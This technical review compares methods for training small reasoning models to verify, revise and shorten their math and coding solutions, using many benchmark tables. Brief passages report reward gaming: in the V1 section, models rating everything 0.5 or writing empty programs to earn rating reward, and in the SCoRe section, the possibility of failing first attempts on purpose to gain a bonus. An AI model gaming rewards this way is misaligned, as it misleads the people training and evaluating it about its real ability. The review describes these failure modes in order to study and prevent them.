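Surprisingly, the models trained to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, even though they were never rewarded for solving anything. The 7B model trained to check also needed only about a quarter of the tokens. Its average score was similar to that of the 7B model trained to solve, but the two differed widely on individual benchmarks. The model trained to check scored 3.8 points higher on MATH500, 5.6 points lower on AMC and 6.4 points lower on AIME 2025.

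The comparison does not show how much either kind of training improved on the original models. For the 1.5B model, Chen and colleagues also report majority-vote scores over 32 samples, including scores for the untrained version. On MATH500, the untrained model scored 52.2%, compared with 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check. On OlympiadBench, the three scores were 22.4%, 23.4% and 25.8%. Learning to check therefore seems to have helped the smallest model by about three points on each benchmark.

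At 7B, the improvement is doubtful. The model trained to solve scored 70.9% on MATH500, and the one trained to check scored 74.7%. RISE reports 73.8% for the same chat model without further training. The two teams used different sampling settings, so small differences mean little, but training to solve may have made this model worse on MATH500. In that case, matching its score is weak evidence of improvement. The difference in trace length may likewise come more from training to solve lengthening the traces than from training to check shortening them.

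### Does learning to solve improve checking?

Chen and colleagues report that learning to check improves solving, but learning to solve hardly improves checking. To test the second claim, they had the models judge solutions written by DeepSeek's distilled 7B model.

| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
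| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The asymmetry is clear at 1.5B and 3B but almost disappears at 7B, where training to solve improved verdicts by 4.4 points and training to check improved them by 5.0. These scores should also be compared with those of a judge that approves every solution. In *First Try Matters*, the same student's final answers were right 64% of the time on average over five of the six benchmarks. If the solutions in this test were right about as often, such a judge would score about as well as the trained 1.5B and 3B models.

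Another experiment seems to contradict the asymmetry. In *From Solving to Verifying*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the Qwen2.5-3B base model with GRPO on answers alone, and its average verdict accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.9%. But solving accuracy also rose, from 28.1% to 38.4%, so part of the gain in verdict accuracy could come from having better solutions to judge. The initial 16.2% is also lower than the model would have scored by always answering "correct" or always answering "incorrect". As with the distilled 1.5B student, much of the remaining gain could therefore come from learning to give a readable verdict.

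Wang and colleagues then added a verdict reward and called the method GRPO-Verif. The model checks each of its solutions once, and the verdicts count for a fifth as much as the answers in training. Average verdict accuracy rose further to 37.1%, while solving accuracy stayed at 38.5%. Most of the verdict gain comes from AMC, where the model gave one response per problem and its correct verdicts rose from 10 to 16 out of 40. Even after this training, rejecting every solution would have been more accurate than the model's verdicts.

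The answer-only models in RISE show the same pattern, since their verdict accuracy stayed close to their solving accuracy at all three sizes. Training on answers can raise verdict accuracy by making more solutions correct, but there is little sign in these experiments that it teaches small models to find their errors.

### Checking first or alternating

Chen and colleagues tested two schedules for training a model to both check and solve. In the first, the model learns to check for 400 steps and then to solve for 600. In the second, a phase of checking follows every few steps of solving. They compared these schedules with training on answers alone and with Zhang and colleagues' method, which mixes both tasks in every step. Each run lasts 1,000 steps. The table shows average solving accuracy.

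| Model | Solving only | Checking only | Mixed | Checking first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Alternating beat training on answers alone at every model size, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. The gain remains without the small AIME and AMC sets, averaging 1.3 points at 1.5B, 3.1 at 3B and 1.3 at 7B on MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva.

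Training to check first was less useful. It scored within half a point of training only to check, so the 600 steps of training to solve added almost nothing. Mixing the tasks lowered the 7B model's average by 1.7 points, although it had helped the distilled 1.5B student. Chen and colleagues argue that the solving objective dominates when both tasks share a training step. Their results are compatible with that, but they report one training run per setting, and another run could change differences of a point or two.

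### V1: comparing two solutions

In all of these methods, the model judges one solution at a time. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, instead show the model two of its solutions to the same problem and ask it to rate both from 1 to 10, because models often give high ratings to every solution they see alone. In one example, a model gave the maximum rating to 12 of its 16 programs for a problem, although only four were correct. Comparing two solutions side by side can reveal a difference that separate ratings miss, such as one program being too slow for large inputs.

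Even without special training, choosing among 16 programs by comparing pairs worked better than rating each one separately. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, comparing pairs raised accuracy on the competitive programming problems in CodeContests from 66.1% to 73.3%. The selection method matters more for programs than for mathematics, where a majority vote over final answers can be used.

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model rather than one of DeepSeek's distilled models, to write programs and compare them. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages for solutions are close to those of RLOO. Test cases determine whether each program is correct. A rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, earns a reward only if it is at least 0.8 for a correct program or at most 0.2 for an incorrect one.

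The threshold stops a model from rating every program 0.5 and collecting half of the maximum reward without judging anything. The team describes a second failure, which arises when both programs in a pair are wrong. The model can start writing empty programs, which are easy to recognise as wrong, and earn high rewards for its ratings while its solutions get worse. The team therefore trained only on pairs with at least one correct program.

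Compared with training on solutions alone, this raised pass@1 by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests, or about 14 of its 165 problems. The trained model was also 6.5 to 7.3 points better at choosing among its own programs than a version trained with separate ratings. As in RISE, training on the model's current solutions produced better judges than training on a fixed set, which Singh and colleagues had generated with the untrained model.

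### Why checking might help solving

Training a model to judge solutions usually adds responses to each training step, so a gain in solving could come from the extra data and computation. The table shows how many responses each method generates per step compared with its answer-only baseline.

| Method | Starting models | Responses per step | Change in solving accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Qwen2.5 base, 1.5B, 3B and 7B | 12.5% more | +0.4, +1.0, +1.2 |
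| GRPO-Verif | Qwen2.5 base, 3B | twice as many | +0.1 |
| Checking only | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 1.5B, 3B and 7B | twice as many | +1.5, +1.0, −0.5 |
| Alternating | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 1.5B, 3B and 7B | about the same | +2.5, +0.9, +1.4 |
| V1 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | the same | +2.9, +2.7, +8.7 on three programming tests |

V1 has the most careful control. The baseline and the jointly trained model both generate eight responses per problem, but the jointly trained model uses four of them for checks, so it learned to solve better from half as many solutions. Singh and colleagues also found that training the baseline for longer with fewer responses did not help. The number of tokens may still differ, because the model has to read two programs for each check.

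The alternating schedule is nearly as well matched, since it reuses solutions from the preceding phase of solving and has the same total number of steps. Training only to check uses the same number of updates as training to solve, but the model must generate both solutions and checks. The model trained only to check writes shorter responses, so it may still process fewer tokens. RISE and GRPO-Verif did not match computation. GRPO-Verif doubled the number of responses without improving solving, so extra computation is not enough to explain the gains elsewhere. Pan and colleagues reduce the extra computation by having the model write its solution and check in a single pass.

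Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained to check notices errors while still solving. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The model trained to check reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve. This is the most direct evidence that checking skill carries over into solving. But the inserted mistakes may be easier to spot than those the model makes itself, and recovering from them may add little to accuracy on ordinary problems.

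The selection of training examples may also matter. Training to check used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and skipped problems that the model always failed. Training to solve had no such filter, so many of its groups on hard problems probably contained only failures and gave no signal. This would hurt the 1.5B model most, and training to check had its largest lead with that model.

Another possibility is that the verdict reward partly works as an answer reward. Language models tend to check a solution by solving the problem again and comparing the two answers. When the original solution is right, as it is in half of the training examples, a verdict reached this way is correct exactly when the new answer is also right. The model would then be rewarded for solving the problem, even though the prompt asks only for a judgment. This could explain how a model learns to solve from verdict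 rewards alone. It fits V1 less well, because two correct programs can look completely different and the model cannot simply compare final answers.

None of these teams measured how often their models checked answers by re-solving the problem. Training one model to check by re-solving and another to check by methods such as substitution, as the S2R team did, would help separate the two explanations if both models generated the same number of responses. Distilled students already write many checks while solving, so learning to judge finished solutions could either make those checks more accurate or merely duplicate them. The 3.7-point gain for the 1.5B student does not show which happened, because it came from a run that added checks to the usual number of solutions.

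## Retrying over several rounds: SCoRe and Self-Trained Verification

The S2R models rejected most of their wrong answers but fixed few of them. Judging answers more accurately does little to help the model fix them, because it still has to find a different solution. SCoRe, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, rewards the model for improving between attempts. Self-Trained Verification, from May 2026, trains a verifier to explain what is wrong with a solution. Neither project used DeepSeek's distilled models.

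### SCoRe and the collapse to unchanged answers

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a problem, told it that its solution might contain an error, and had it answer again. The model received the same instruction whether its first answer was right or wrong, and it gave no separate verdict on that answer. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash for mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro for programming, neither of which is a distilled reasoning model.

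Before training, the model's second attempt lowered accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 52.6% to 41.4%, because it fixed 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 right ones. SFT on pairs of wrong and right solutions mostly made the model cautious about changing its answers. When the team added pairs in which both solutions were right, the second attempt no longer fixed or spoiled any of the 500 answers.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for the second answer had a similar result. Both attempts improved during training, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model increasingly repeated its first answer. The reward allows this because a model that gets 60% of problems right at first and copies its answers scores the same on the second attempt as one that gets 50% right at first and then fixes a fifth of its errors. Copying is probably easier to learn, and once the model usually copies, few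 rollouts contain a correction to reinforce.

SCoRe counters this collapse in two stages, both trained with RLOO. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write. The model cannot raise its reward much through better first attempts, so it has to learn to change them. The second stage drops the strong penalty and rewards both attempts. If r₁ and r₂ are the answer rewards for the two attempts, the second attempt also gets a bonus of

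α · (r₂ − r₁)

where α is preferably above 1. With α = 2, the total reward is 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones and −1 for spoiling a right answer.

On MATH, first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus, so there is little sign that the model got first attempts wrong on purpose, even though doing so could increase its reward.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
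|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
| SFT on wrong and right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |

Kumar and colleagues report that self-correction improved by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. SCoRe's model did this on 7 problems instead of 79, while the number of wrong answers it fixed rose only from 23 to 29. Its second attempt scored only 2.6 points, or 13 problems, higher than the first attempt of the model trained on single attempts, even though it wrote two solutions.

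The gain from retrying was larger in programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. The model fixed 25 incorrect programs and broke 5 that had been correct.

### Training a verifier to explain errors

SCoRe's model gets no feedback on its first solution before it tries again. In Self-Trained Verification (STV), a verifier writes feedback on each solution, and a generator uses the feedback to revise it. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) used Qwen3-8B for both roles. Qwen3-8B is a distilled model, so it is more like DeepSeek's students than the Gemini models are.

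An answer key can show that a solution is wrong but not where the mistake is. Finding the mistake is easier with a correct solution for comparison, so Wu and Raghunathan give one to a copy of the verifier. The verifier being trained sees only the problem and the attempted solution. It writes a verdict and feedback, and training moves its predictions at each token towards those of the copy. Training also uses a reward based on the verifier's verdict. At test time, the verifier works without a reference solution.

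If the verifier rejects a solution, the generator receives the solution and the feedback, then writes a new one. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or after 20 rounds. Wu and Raghunathan tested this loop on two sets of about 150 mathematics problems each. Qwen3-8B had solved the "Hard" problems in fewer than 20% of its attempts and had failed the "Hardest" problems in all 32 attempts.

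With an untrained verifier, accuracy soon stopped rising. Training the verifier only on verdict rewards helped slightly, and SFT on the informed copy's feedback did not help. With STV, accuracy kept rising over 20 rounds and reached 5.5% on the Hardest set and 27.4% on the Hard set, where the untrained verifier reached 20.6%. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large as the 8B model in the loop, scored 2.7% and 17.8% on the same two sets without verification. This comparison favours the loop, which can call the 8B model up to 41 times per problem, while the 32B model gets one attempt.

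Better verdicts explain only part of the gain. In one test, Wu and Raghunathan took the verdicts from the answer key and varied only the feedback. Feedback from the untrained model raised final accuracy on the Hard set by 5.2 points over just stating that the solution seemed incorrect. STV feedback added another 3.2 points.

The gains were larger on hard science questions from the SciKnowEval benchmark, which the team split into two sets in the same way. Untrained self-verification barely changed accuracy, which went from 1.5% to 2.1% on the harder set and from 11.5% to 11.4% on the other. STV raised accuracy to 21.0% and 42.4%, respectively. Adhinarta and colleagues describe SciKnowEval questions as multiple choice with four options. If Wu and Raghunathan used questions of this type, some of the gain could come from elimination, since a generator told that its answer is wrong has only three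 options left.

### After answer rewards stop helping

Wu and Raghunathan also trained a generator with answer rewards until it stopped improving. It then solved 10.8% of the Hardest problems and 37.2% of the Hard ones on its first attempt. This training made the model only slightly better at checking its own solutions, but an STV verifier started from the same model raised its accuracy substantially over the rounds of retrying.

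They then continued training this generator inside the loop, using a frozen STV verifier and rewarding correct final solutions. Its first attempts, made without a verifier at test time, also improved, from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest set and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard set. Ordinary training for the same number of extra steps brought no gain.

First-attempt accuracy over both sets rose from 23.7% to 29.8% even when the generator checked its own work during training and no part of the system saw a reference solution. With the STV verifier, it reached 31.2%. One likely reason for these gains is that feedback helps the generator reach some correct answers on problems it would otherwise always fail, which gives the answer reward successes to reinforce.

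Unlike in SCoRe's early experiments, rewarding the final answer did not make the model stop revising. With self-verification, accuracy rose by 6.7 points over 20 rounds before the model was trained in the loop, and by 9.6 points afterwards. The model may have kept revising because copying the first answer is a poor strategy on problems where that answer is usually wrong.

### Spending the same compute on fresh attempts

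A model that starts again from scratch will solve some problems it has just failed because its samples vary. An improvement over the first attempt therefore does not show that the model used its earlier solution or its feedback. A comparison with fresh attempts that use the same total compute and are given only the problem is necessary as a control.

*When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?* (Yao, 2026), a student report from a Stanford course, compared fresh attempts with feedback-based repairs on 800 failed attempts by a 0.5B model at combining given numbers to reach a target. The model was not a distilled reasoning model. Fresh attempts solved 6.9% of these cases. The best of four kinds of feedback, which gave the value the model's expression had produced, led to a repair in 4.8%. Feedback taken from a different failed attempt led to a repair in 3.8%, so the model seems to have made little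 use of the content. The most detailed feedback did worst, at 2.5%. Fresh attempts also did best in repeat runs with two other random seeds.

Yao then fine-tuned the model on its successful fresh attempts, which raised pass@1 from 8.6% to 16.8%. Fine-tuning on its successful repairs instead raised pass@1 to between 10.8% and 12.0%. There were more successful fresh attempts to train on, so the difference partly reflects the amount of data.

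*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) reports a stronger test on larger models, comparing seven prompting methods with a majority vote that uses the same number of generated tokens. The models were Qwen2.5-Instruct at 1.5B, 3B and 7B, with no training for self-correction, and each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH500. The vote was reliably better in 10 of the 36 comparisons, and a prompting method was reliably better in none.

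One of these methods, Self-Refine, has the model criticise and rewrite its answer three times. On MATH500, the 7B model scored 66.7% with Self-Refine and 73.0% with a vote that used the same amount of compute. A single answer also scored 66.7%, with about a fifth of the tokens. In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single answer.

Another method, Reflexion, retries only if the model judges its answer to be wrong. The 1.5B model did not retry on any of the 300 questions. When Mirzaei forced the 7B model to reflect and retry three times, it scored 10.1 points lower on MATH500 than the vote did with the same amount of compute.

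*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin et al., 2026) tries to divide compute more sensibly between revisions and fresh attempts. Its system revises a solution until the model reproduces it word for word, then starts a new one. On MATH500, 49% of first revisions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct changed nothing. Revision raised the accuracy of individual solutions by 0.5 to 2.4 points, but the same compute then produced only about a sixth as many votes. At the largest budget, the system matched a plain majority vote on MATH500, AMC and AIME 2024, and scored up to 7.3 points lower on OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. Its main advantage was speed. On some of the MATH500 problems, it matched the vote's accuracy in a median of 78.5 seconds, compared with 176.5 for the vote.

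Retrying works better when the model gets new information from outside. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that when models repaired their programs using error messages, up to five attempts matched or beat five independent samples on HumanEval for three of four models, and used fewer tokens for all four. A math problem with only a final answer provides no comparable feedback at test time.

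Training can also make revision a better use of compute than sampling more solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, SCoRe's model gained 7.4 points from a majority vote over fresh attempts, and 10.5 points from sampling 16 solutions and revising each once. Wu and Raghunathan compared each number of refinement rounds with an equal number of fresh solutions, from which the verifier picked one it accepted. Refinement worked better for both the original generator and the one trained inside the loop.

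Refinement was less accurate than fresh attempts for the generator that had trained to convergence on answer rewards alone. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to the generator having practised only first attempts and never learned to use feedback. Both methods were still more accurate with the STV verifier than with the base verifier. Students such as Skywork-OR1 and JustRL also trained only on single answers, so refinement could do worse than fresh attempts for them too.

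### ReTeach: moving the retries into training

Several rounds of retrying make every answer slower. *ReTeach* (Tang, Li and Yu, 2026), which Tencent researchers published in October, uses retries only during training and produces a model that answers in one pass. The starting model is Qwen3-8B. When it fails a problem, a slowly updated copy of the model reads the failed attempt, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. The copy gets up to two tries, and its only feedback is whether each answer is right.

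The student learns by self-distillation, from a copy of itself that has extra information. The copy is given the reflection and the earlier attempts, and predicts the next token at each position in the student's original failed attempt. Training moves the student's predictions towards the copy's, rather than making the student imitate the successful retry. The reflection can therefore lower the probability of a particular wrong step, whereas RLOO and GRPO assign the same advantage to the whole attempt.

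Average accuracy across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and tool use rose from 61.9% to 65.5%, while GRPO reached 64.1%. On the three mathematics competitions, the gains over GRPO were 2.1 points on AIME 2024, 0.1 on AIME 2025 and 1.7 on HMMT 2025. Results for a single benchmark varied by about a point between training runs, so the advantage over GRPO is small but probably real.

The written reflections seem to matter a little. On physics questions, removing them but keeping the retries lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 62.9%. A second round of retries added 0.7 points and a third only 0.1. But Tang and colleagues kept the failed attempts in the model's context, so these results do not show whether fresh attempts would have worked as well.

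ReTeach's science and tool-use scores also come from held-out parts of the datasets it trained on. Adhinarta and colleagues found that this kind of test can make self-distillation look better than it is. They trained Qwen3-8B on one science subject at a time with SDPO, a related method in which the copy of the model is shown a successful attempt by the student. SDPO raised accuracy on chemistry from 41.3% to 77.7%, a larger gain than GRPO's. But training with SDPO on any of the four science subjects lowered average accuracy on the other domains by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about one. ReTeach's mathematics results are more reassuring, because the test problems come from different sources than the training problems.

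### How self-distillation can remove backtracking

Self-distillation can also damage the habits a distilled student learned from its teacher. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied this in DeepSeek's 7B student. On 100 difficult problems, the student wrote about 13,000 tokens per response, including 183 words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". When the prompt included a full solution, the student had no need to check its steps, and its responses shrank to about 1,900 tokens with 9 such words.

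The team then fine-tuned the student on 800 of its own correct responses. When the student had written them without help, its AIME 2024 accuracy changed little, from 54.8% to 51.0%. When it had written them with the solution in view, it learned to write as if it already knew the solution, and its accuracy fell to 20.2% on AIME 2024 and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500.

SDPO caused a similar loss when the copy saw a full solution. It reduced AIME 2024 accuracy by about 40%, whereas GRPO raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0% and made words of doubt slightly more common.

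These words could just be a sign of more careful reasoning, so Kim and colleagues tested their effect directly by penalising ten of them during GRPO training, even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. The experiment does not separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of writing shorter responses. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), from the same group, SFT on 800 correct traces without expressions of doubt lowered the 32B student's AIME 2024 score from 80.0% to 43.3%, a loss of 11 problems out of 30.

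The problem seems to come from showing the copy the solution, since distillation without the solution can help. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to match a teacher's predictions on the student's own traces. The table shows the student's average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Teacher | Sees the solution | Accuracy after training |
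|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0 |
| A copy of Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 30.8 |

When the student considered changing course, the uninformed teacher tended to support words such as "wait", while the informed one discouraged them. The trained models then rechecked and backtracked less, even after adjusting for their shorter responses. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise measured a sharp drop in words expressing doubt per 1,000 tokens, and lower accuracy, in the same 1.7B model.

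The damage can go unnoticed in tests with a low token limit. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the models that Kaur and colleagues trained matched or beat the originals because they reached an answer sooner. They fell behind when the limit was above 32,000 tokens, which left the original models room to find and fix mistakes.

STV also learns from a copy that has seen the solution, but the copy trains the verifier and does not change how the generator reasons. ReTeach's copy never sees a reference solution, which may help explain why ReTeach's mathematics scores rose. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) still show the copy the solution but change its internal activity to make it more likely to reconsider its work. On AIME and HMMT, their models were more accurate than models trained with ordinary self-distillation, and they reconsidered their work about as often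 as before training.

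## Length penalties and unnecessary checking in distilled models

Self-distillation made students recheck less as a side effect. A length penalty is designed to reduce rechecking by rewarding short correct solutions more than long ones. A reward based only on the final answer does not penalize useless rechecks unless they push the trace past a cutoff.

These rechecks take up a large part of the output. In *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the correct answer first appeared 58.7% of the way through the trace for DeepSeek's 7B student and 56.1% for the 1.5B student, so over 40% of the reasoning came afterwards. *First Try Matters* found only 15% of the 7B student's tokens after its first answer, but it used a different extractor and left out the easy GSM8K problems.

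How much of a reasoning trace can be cut depends heavily on the problem's difficulty. *REA-RL* (Deng, Jiao et al., 2025) used a 32B model to find where the 7B student first reached an answer, cut the trace there and made the student answer at once. This removed 38% of the tokens on GSM8K but only 6% on the harder AIME 2024, and average accuracy over five benchmarks stayed at about 80%. Cutting the last fifth of every trace's reasoning saved about as many tokens overall but lowered average accuracy by 6 points.

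Imitation teaches students little about when to stop. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, point out that SFT treats the end-of-text token like any other and shows it only once per trace. In one wrong response, a distilled model wrote "wait" 577 times. In another, the 1.5B student repeated a paragraph until it reached its length limit. The end token was usually among the five most likely next tokens after each repetition, so a fairly small change in probabilities might be enough to make the model stop.

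### Rewarding short correct traces

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained both students with the reward

R = C · (1 − α · σ((L − m)/s))

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the length of the trace. The lengths of the correct rollouts on the same problem have mean m and standard deviation s. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps the penalty between 0 and 1, and α sets its weight.

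Suppose the correct rollouts on a problem average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and α is 0.2. A correct trace of 3,000 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.946, and one of 5,000 tokens gets 1 − 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.854. A correct trace of any length gets at least 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0, so the model never gains reward by giving up a correct answer to save tokens.

A check now has to raise accuracy enough to offset the penalty for its length. If it adds 500 tokens to a 4,000-token trace, the reward for a correct answer falls from 0.9 to about 0.876. On a problem the model would otherwise solve 90% of the time, the check must raise the success rate by 2.5 percentage points to make up for this. At a success rate of 30%, it needs to add only 0.8 points, because wrong answers carry no length penalty. The reward therefore discourages checking less on hard problems. But m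 and s come from the model's current rollouts, so a trace that counts as short early in training may count as long later, and the pressure to shorten continues.

Arora and Zanette used the leave-one-out (RLOO) advantage in PPO's clipped objective and did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight rollouts on a problem are correct, four with 3,000 tokens and four with 5,000. With α = 0.2, RLOO gives the short ones an advantage of +0.053 and the long ones −0.053. GRPO, which does divide by the standard deviation, would give them +1 and −1, whatever the value of α. A slight preference for brevity would then have as much influence as correctness has in a group with half its answers right and half wrong. When Arora and Zanette tried dividing by the standard deviation, traces shortened rapidly and accuracy fell sharply. Direct comparisons of RLOO and GRPO on plain answer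 rewards found mostly small differences, but the choice matters a great deal with a length penalty.

### Results from GSM8K to AIME

The training set had 3,200 problems. Each run lasted 100 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. Runs took about 20 hours, using four GPUs for the 1.5B student and eight for the 7B. On the training problems, the penalty cut token use by up to half while accuracy stayed at its starting level. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with the average token count in brackets.

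| Penalty weight α | 1.5B: GSM8K | 1.5B: MATH500 | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: MATH500 | 7B: AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 76.3 (676) | 84.7 (5,310) | 32.0 (16,067) | 92.6 (1,626) | 93.3 (4,044) | 55.7 (13,173) |
| 0 | 85.8 (1,283) | 85.3 (3,469) | 29.7 (13,097) | 93.6 (1,346) | 92.7 (3,340) | 53.7 (11,725) |
| 0.05 | 85.2 (774) | 82.7 (2,818) | 31.7 (9,399) | 92.7 (943) | 92.3 (3,259) | 56.0 (10,768) |
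| 0.1 | 83.2 (688) | 81.9 (2,692) | 32.0 (11,570) | 91.7 (813) | 92.1 (2,824) | 51.3 (10,893) |
| 0.2 | 79.5 (296) | 82.9 (2,350) | 28.3 (10,429) | 88.9 (249) | 88.3 (1,978) | 53.3 (9,209) |
| 0.4 | 68.9 (151) | 73.0 (1,716) | 26.3 (8,879) | 82.3 (106) | 83.3 (1,719) | 51.3 (9,832) |

Even without the penalty (α = 0), traces on MATH500 shrank by 35% for the 1.5B student and 17% for the 7B student, so the α = 0 row is the fairest baseline for measuring the penalty's effect. Relative to that row, a weight of 0.1 cut the 7B student's token use by 40% on GSM8K, with a 1.9-point drop in score, and by 15% on MATH500, with a 0.6-point drop.

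The length penalty reduced accuracy most on the easier benchmarks. At α = 0.4, the 7B student's error rate on GSM8K rose from 6.4% without a penalty to 17.7%, while its accuracy on AIME fell by only 2.4 points, less than one problem. It used 92% fewer tokens on GSM8K but only 16% fewer on AIME. The formula compares each trace with others on the same problem, so the penalty is as strong for a 1,000-token solution as for a 10,000-token one. On easy problems, the model can also find much shorter solutions that still succeed most of the time.

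In one of the paper's examples, the original 7B student writes more than a page to answer 1 + 1. It checks the sum using number lines, Python, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms, and gets 2 every time. After training with α = 0.4, its reasoning is three sentences long. The lost checks were unnecessary for that question, but the trained model was 10 points less accurate than the original student on GSM8K.

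Simpler ways of saving tokens worked less well. Stopping the original 7B student at 12,000 tokens on AIME gave 48.0% accuracy with 8,911 tokens on average, compared with 53.3% and 9,209 tokens for the length penalty with α = 0.2. SFT on the student's own shortest correct solutions reduced AIME accuracy to 20.0%. The AIME scores average ten samples per problem, so differences of a few points between penalty weights mean little.

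### DLER and the role of optimization

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that earlier methods lost accuracy because of how they optimized the reward, more than because of the penalty they chose. This team at NVIDIA used the bluntest penalty available, a reward of 0 for any trace over 4,000 tokens, and made three changes to GRPO:

- They divided advantages by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch instead of each problem's group. Cutting traces at 4,000 tokens makes rewards noisier, which distorts the per-group figure.
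- They raised the upper clipping limit to 1.28. The tokens that clipping affected were often words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which the model needs in order to try a different approach.
- They used DAPO's dynamic sampling. At the start, nearly half of the problems gave only zeros, mostly because all 16 rollouts were too long.

The table again shows accuracy and average tokens.

| Benchmark | 1.5B: original | 1.5B: DLER | 7B: original | 7B: DLER |
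|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.3 (5,500) | 87.0 (1,652) | 93.6 (3,999) | 94.2 (1,634) |
| AIME 2024 | 29.8 (16,916) | 34.4 (3,551) | 55.4 (13,241) | 55.6 (3,230) |
| AMC | 62.0 (10,967) | 70.5 (2,537) | 82.9 (7,461) | 84.4 (2,512) |
| Minerva | 38.4 (7,494) | 43.6 (2,029) | 49.8 (5,199) | 53.9 (2,058) |
| OlympiadBench | 44.1 (11,620) | 48.3 (2,563) | 58.2 (8,837) | 60.5 (2,592) |

DLER cut average response length by 77% for the 1.5B student and 69% for the 7B, and accuracy did not fall on any benchmark. This is a much better result than Arora and Zanette's, although DLER's training run was longer, at 450 steps for the 7B student, and used about 40,000 problems.

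To test their main claim, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B student with the same recipe but several other penalties. Each gave a different balance of accuracy and length, and none was clearly better on both. One of these penalties, Laser, did better under the DLER recipe than in the models its developers released, but this comparison is weaker evidence because those models may differ in other training settings. Batch-wise division by itself added about 3 points on AIME, or one problem. This gain is small, but it fits Arora and Zanette's finding, since both teams got better results by not rescaling each problem's rewards separately.

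The recipe does not transfer perfectly to stronger models. On Nemotron-8B, another open reasoning model, it cut tokens by 55% but lowered AIME accuracy from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that public training problems are too easy for such a model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest parameter changes from training, scaled down, to the original model.

Training also reduced the benefit of retries. The 7B student's pass@1 on AIME hardly changed, but its pass@16 fell from 83.3% to 75.2%. The 1.5B student's pass@16 fell from 71.6% to 67.1%. Liu and colleagues emphasize speed instead. The trained 7B model can write 256 solutions in 85 seconds and reach the same 83.3% that the original reaches with 16 solutions in 221 seconds. But someone without the answer key would have to find a correct solution among 256 rather than 16.

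### The length at which accuracy peaks

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained the 1.5B student many times with different length penalties and strengths, including Arora and Zanette's formula with α up to 1. On all four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was highest at an intermediate trace length. Giving every run the same GPU time did not remove the disadvantage of very short traces. Allowing 64,000 tokens at test time did not help the longest traces, so truncation does not explain their lower accuracy.

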